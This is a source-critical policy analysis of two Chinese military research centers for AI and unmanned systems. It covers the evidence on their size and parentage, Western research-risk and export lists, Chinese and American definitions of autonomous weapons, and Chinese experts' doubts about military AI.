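The fullest English-language description of the two centers is one paragraph in Allen's February 2019 report for CNAS, which at least one later article probably repeats. The US and Canadian governments have put NUDT, but not NIIDT, on lists of risky research partners. Chinese defense experts express both enthusiasm and doubt about military AI, but they write mostly about the PLA in general.

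### Were the centers among the largest in the world?

Allen's report for CNAS ranks the centers among the largest and fastest-growing government AI research organizations in the world. It is unclear whether he means each center, with its 100 or so researchers, or the two together. He doesn't name any other government organization, so readers can't tell how many he considered or how big they were.

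He compares the centers with only two organizations, both of which were companies and larger. SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, had about 600 full-time research staff, roughly three times as many researchers as the two centers together. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, had about 700 employees in all and spent more than $400 million a year.

The ranking could still be right. Companies and universities employed many of the world's AI researchers in 2019, so a government center might not have needed many people to rank high. But the ranking depends on what counts as one organization, since a large national laboratory may have just as many AI researchers spread across its departments. Allen also counts everyone at the unmanned systems center, though some may have worked on engines or airframes instead of AI.

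"Fastest-growing" is a weak claim because the centers were about a year old. Any new center grows quickly from zero, and some of the growth may have come from transfers from other PLA units.

Allen gives no budget, which would be another measure of size. He says Chinese-educated AI researchers generally earn much less than Western ones, so the AI center's spending is hard to estimate from its headcount. At DeepMind's rate of spending per employee, 100 people would cost about $57 million a year, but the center probably spent much less. No public headcount exists for either center after February 2019, so the ranking is a judgment about that time only.

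Allen's other strong claim is his inference that the AI center "likely does classified work" for the Chinese military and intelligence community. Classified military work would be unsurprising, but the claim about intelligence work needs more support. Allen doesn't say whether he means the PLA's own intelligence units or the Ministry of State Security, a separate civilian service.

The only other evidence is circumstantial. The NIIDT team that was hiring in 2024 required a political check for some posts, but militaries vet people for many jobs that involve no secret research, and the team may not have belonged to the AI center.

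### Does a second source confirm Allen's account?

Jieruo Li, a part-time researcher at an institute in Chengdu, wrote *Artificial Intelligence Technology and China's Defense System* for a US Air Force journal around 2022. Li writes that the Ministry of National Defense established the two centers to research AI and unmanned systems. Because she works in China, a reader could easily take this as Chinese confirmation of Allen's account.

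Li's sentence about the centers probably isn't independent of Allen's report. She gives no source for it, and it closely resembles the heading above Allen's paragraph, including the unusual credit to the ministry. She knew the report, since she cites it later in her article when discussing China's weaknesses in AI talent and software. She leaves out NIIDT, the founding date, the leaders and the headcounts, and adds no facts about the centers that Allen didn't have. Both could have relied on a Chinese announcement, but neither cites one.

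Kania's *Minds at War* is better evidence that the two centers exist. It also describes separate units for AI and unmanned systems within NIIDT, but it places the institute under AMS, so Kania can't simply have copied Allen. It doesn't support Allen's ranking or his claim about classified work.

### What have Western governments said?

In its 2021 annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, the Pentagon wrote that AMS had to ensure that the PLA's theory and doctrine made full use of AI and autonomous systems. Li and *DOD's 2021 China Military Power Report*, a summary from the Council on Foreign Relations, both quote this sentence, so they rely on the same source. The sentence is about doctrine, which is mainly a job for the academy's theorists, not NIIDT's engineers.

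The December 2025 edition of the Pentagon's report on China's military covers developments in 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), officials wrote that China had continued to invest in AI for uses including unmanned systems and decision-making assistance. They also wrote that programs linking civilian and military research gave the PLA a chance to use recent breakthroughs by private companies. The two centers might work on these subjects, but the article is about the PLA as a whole.

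Governments also publish lists of foreign institutions that they consider risky research partners. In July 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, released a list of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. It says their activities make it more likely that someone will misappropriate research funded by the US government. The full list is in the University of Pittsburgh's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*. The Canadian equivalent is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024). NIIDT is on neither list, but several institutions connected with it are:

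| Institution | Connection with NIIDT | US list, July 2026 | Canadian list, January 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIIDT | – | No | No |
| AMS | Parent, on the better-supported account | No | Yes |
| NUDT | Parent, according to Allen | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | Co-authors of the chatbot paper | Yes | Yes |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Shares an author of the speech paper | Yes | Yes |
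| Tianjin University | Co-authors of the robot and speech papers | Yes | Yes |
| Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center | Shares most authors of the robot and speech papers | No | No |

The dispute over NIIDT's parent therefore matters in practice, because an American university might treat NIIDT as part of a listed institution if it belonged to NUDT. The evidence suggests that it belongs to AMS, and neither NIIDT nor AMS is on the US list. Another part of AMS apparently is, since the list includes the Academy of Military Medical Sciences "and affiliates", with 11 alternative names.

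Canada's list, by contrast, includes AMS itself. Canada's federal research funders will not support a project in a sensitive technology if any researcher on it is affiliated with a listed organization or receives money or other support from one. But the only other name listed for AMS is its abbreviation, so a university checking a researcher from NIIDT would have to know that the institute is part of AMS.

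The Canadian government warns that unlisted institutions may still pose a risk, so NIIDT's absence from a list doesn't mean that either government considers it safe. A listing would also be little evidence of the quality of its research, since these lists are about the risks of working with an institution.

The Entity List is the US government's list of foreign organizations for which exporters need a license. NUDT appears on the undated copy in the University of Georgia's *Export Control*. The government changes the list often, so an exporter would have to check the current version for NIIDT and AMS under each of their English names.

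### "Intelligentized" and "autonomous" weapons

Outsiders also have trouble judging the technology itself. Kania (2020) wrote in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that nobody could assess with high confidence how mature China's autonomous weapons were, or whether the PLA had fielded the more autonomous ones. A drone under remote control can look exactly like one that flies itself. The Chinese military and arms companies also choose what to reveal, and some of it may be meant to mislead.

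Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met the PLA's own definition of an "AI weapon", but she thought its capabilities very likely went well beyond what open sources show. Her caution is a reason to doubt confident claims that the PLA is either behind or ahead.

Translation adds to the difficulty. According to Kania, Chinese military strategists and scientists write about "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" (智能化武器) more often than "autonomous weapons" (自主武器). As early as 2011, the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania suggests that the Chinese terms put more emphasis on how cleverly a weapon finds and attacks a target. The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether it can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

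Suppose an officer picks a ship and fires a missile at it, and the missile's software then works out a route around the ship's defenses. A Chinese engineer could reasonably call the missile intelligentized, but it would not be autonomous under the American definition, because a person selected the target. "Unmanned" (无人) only means that nobody is on board, so the name of the unmanned systems center doesn't show how much autonomy its machines have.

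Chinese diplomats have used a much narrower definition of autonomous weapons. At a United Nations meeting in April 2018, the Chinese delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it said had these characteristics:

1. They are lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
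5. They learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, almost nothing qualifies. A drone that spent an hour hunting for tanks and attacked them without human approval would fall outside the ban if its operator could recall it. Kania points out that no military seems to want a weapon it can't stop, and that an indiscriminate weapon would already violate the laws of war. Allen, in his report for CNAS, called the definition "bizarrely narrow" and thought a ban based on it would be useless.

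Both analysts suspect that China wanted credit for supporting a ban while it went on developing autonomous weapons. Allen considers the UN paper the strongest sign that China might be insincere, but he adds that countries often take part in arms races that worry them. One Chinese official told him privately that AI could make states more willing to use force, because they would risk fewer of their own people. In any case, the 2018 position would leave NIIDT free to work on nearly any autonomous weapon that a military might want.

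### Official enthusiasm and expert doubts

Xi's instructions to AMS in 2017 and 2018 are the most direct official calls for innovation at the academy. The 2019 defense white paper is more general and, in a passage Kania quotes, warns of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap with other militaries. Since AMS scholars draft these white papers, the passage probably reflects thinking at the academy, but it isn't a plan for either center.

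Some of the boldest Chinese predictions come from people with a commercial interest in the technology. In October 2018 the arms executive Zeng Yi said that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025, according to Allen's report for CNAS. In March 2026 Wang and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, still described the PLA's work on drone swarms as an active area of development, not a mature capability.

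In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the CMC, criticized poor-quality equipment and false reports to the commission's leaders, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025). His remarks were about military equipment, not research institutes, but they are a reason to be careful with official claims of success.

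Chinese defense experts also have doubts about the technology. For the 2024 CSET report on China's military AI roadblocks, Sam Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty of these were by people at PLA institutions, 16 by people in the defense industry and 12 by academics at universities outside the PLA. The rest came from other organizations or gave no affiliation.

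Many of these experts thought the PLA was behind the US military in AI. They worried about hacking and about losing communications in a major war. They also saw problems with military data, advanced sensors, technical standards and testing. Several feared that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians, fire on friendly forces, or start or escalate a war.

These articles were written for other Chinese specialists, so the doubts in them are unlikely to have been meant to mislead foreigners. But Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of weaknesses, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. This is sensible, but it could overstate the problems, since an engineer may recommend better sensors even when the existing ones are good. As Bresnick acknowledges, the writers may also not have known about the PLA's most advanced secret work.

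For the RAND study, which covers a later period, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 academic journals with PLA connections, along with military press reports and statements by senior officers. Much of this writing is about using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Chinese researchers wanted to combine information from land, sea, air and space, coordinate groups of machines, and keep data moving between them. Logistics was another common subject.

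Some of these topics, especially swarm networking and communications, resemble the fields Allen listed for the AI center. But many parts of the PLA do this work. In January 2026, for example, Chinese state television reported that NUDT researchers had tested software that let one person control more than 200 drones. A Chinese military paper on drone swarms could therefore easily have no connection to NIIDT.

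The PLA writers said the military lacked data and good enough algorithms and that many commanders didn't understand AI well. They also worried that adversaries could exploit hidden weaknesses in AI systems. Wang and colleagues conclude that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognize the difficulties of adopting AI.

The two studies seem to disagree about escalation. Bresnick found experts who worried that AI could start or escalate a war, but Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation in the PLA's publications. The studies may differ because they covered different writers. Only about a third of the 59 articles Bresnick reviewed were by identified PLA authors, and he chose the articles because they discussed obstacles. This explanation is simpler than the alternatives, that the PLA lost interest in the subject or discouraged people from writing about it.

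Both studies' main findings are about Chinese defense experts or the PLA in general, not NIIDT. One article in the RAND sample may come from AMS, but Wang and colleagues attribute it to the academy's Strategic Consultation Center in one place and seemingly to an army brigade in another, neither of which is one of the two centers.

The PLA's purchasing records are another kind of evidence. Li's article, *Artificial Intelligence Technology and China's Defense System*, cites a 2021 CSET study of more than 300 contracts for AI equipment, which found that AI accounted for about 2 percent of the PLA's contracts between April and November 2020. Bresnick and two colleagues published another study of the PLA's AI contracts in 2025. Earlier CSET research found that the PLA was buying AI to analyze intelligence, predict when equipment will need repair, navigate and recognize targets. These records show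 more about what the PLA buys from suppliers than about what its own researchers do, so a center could be very active and hardly appear in them.
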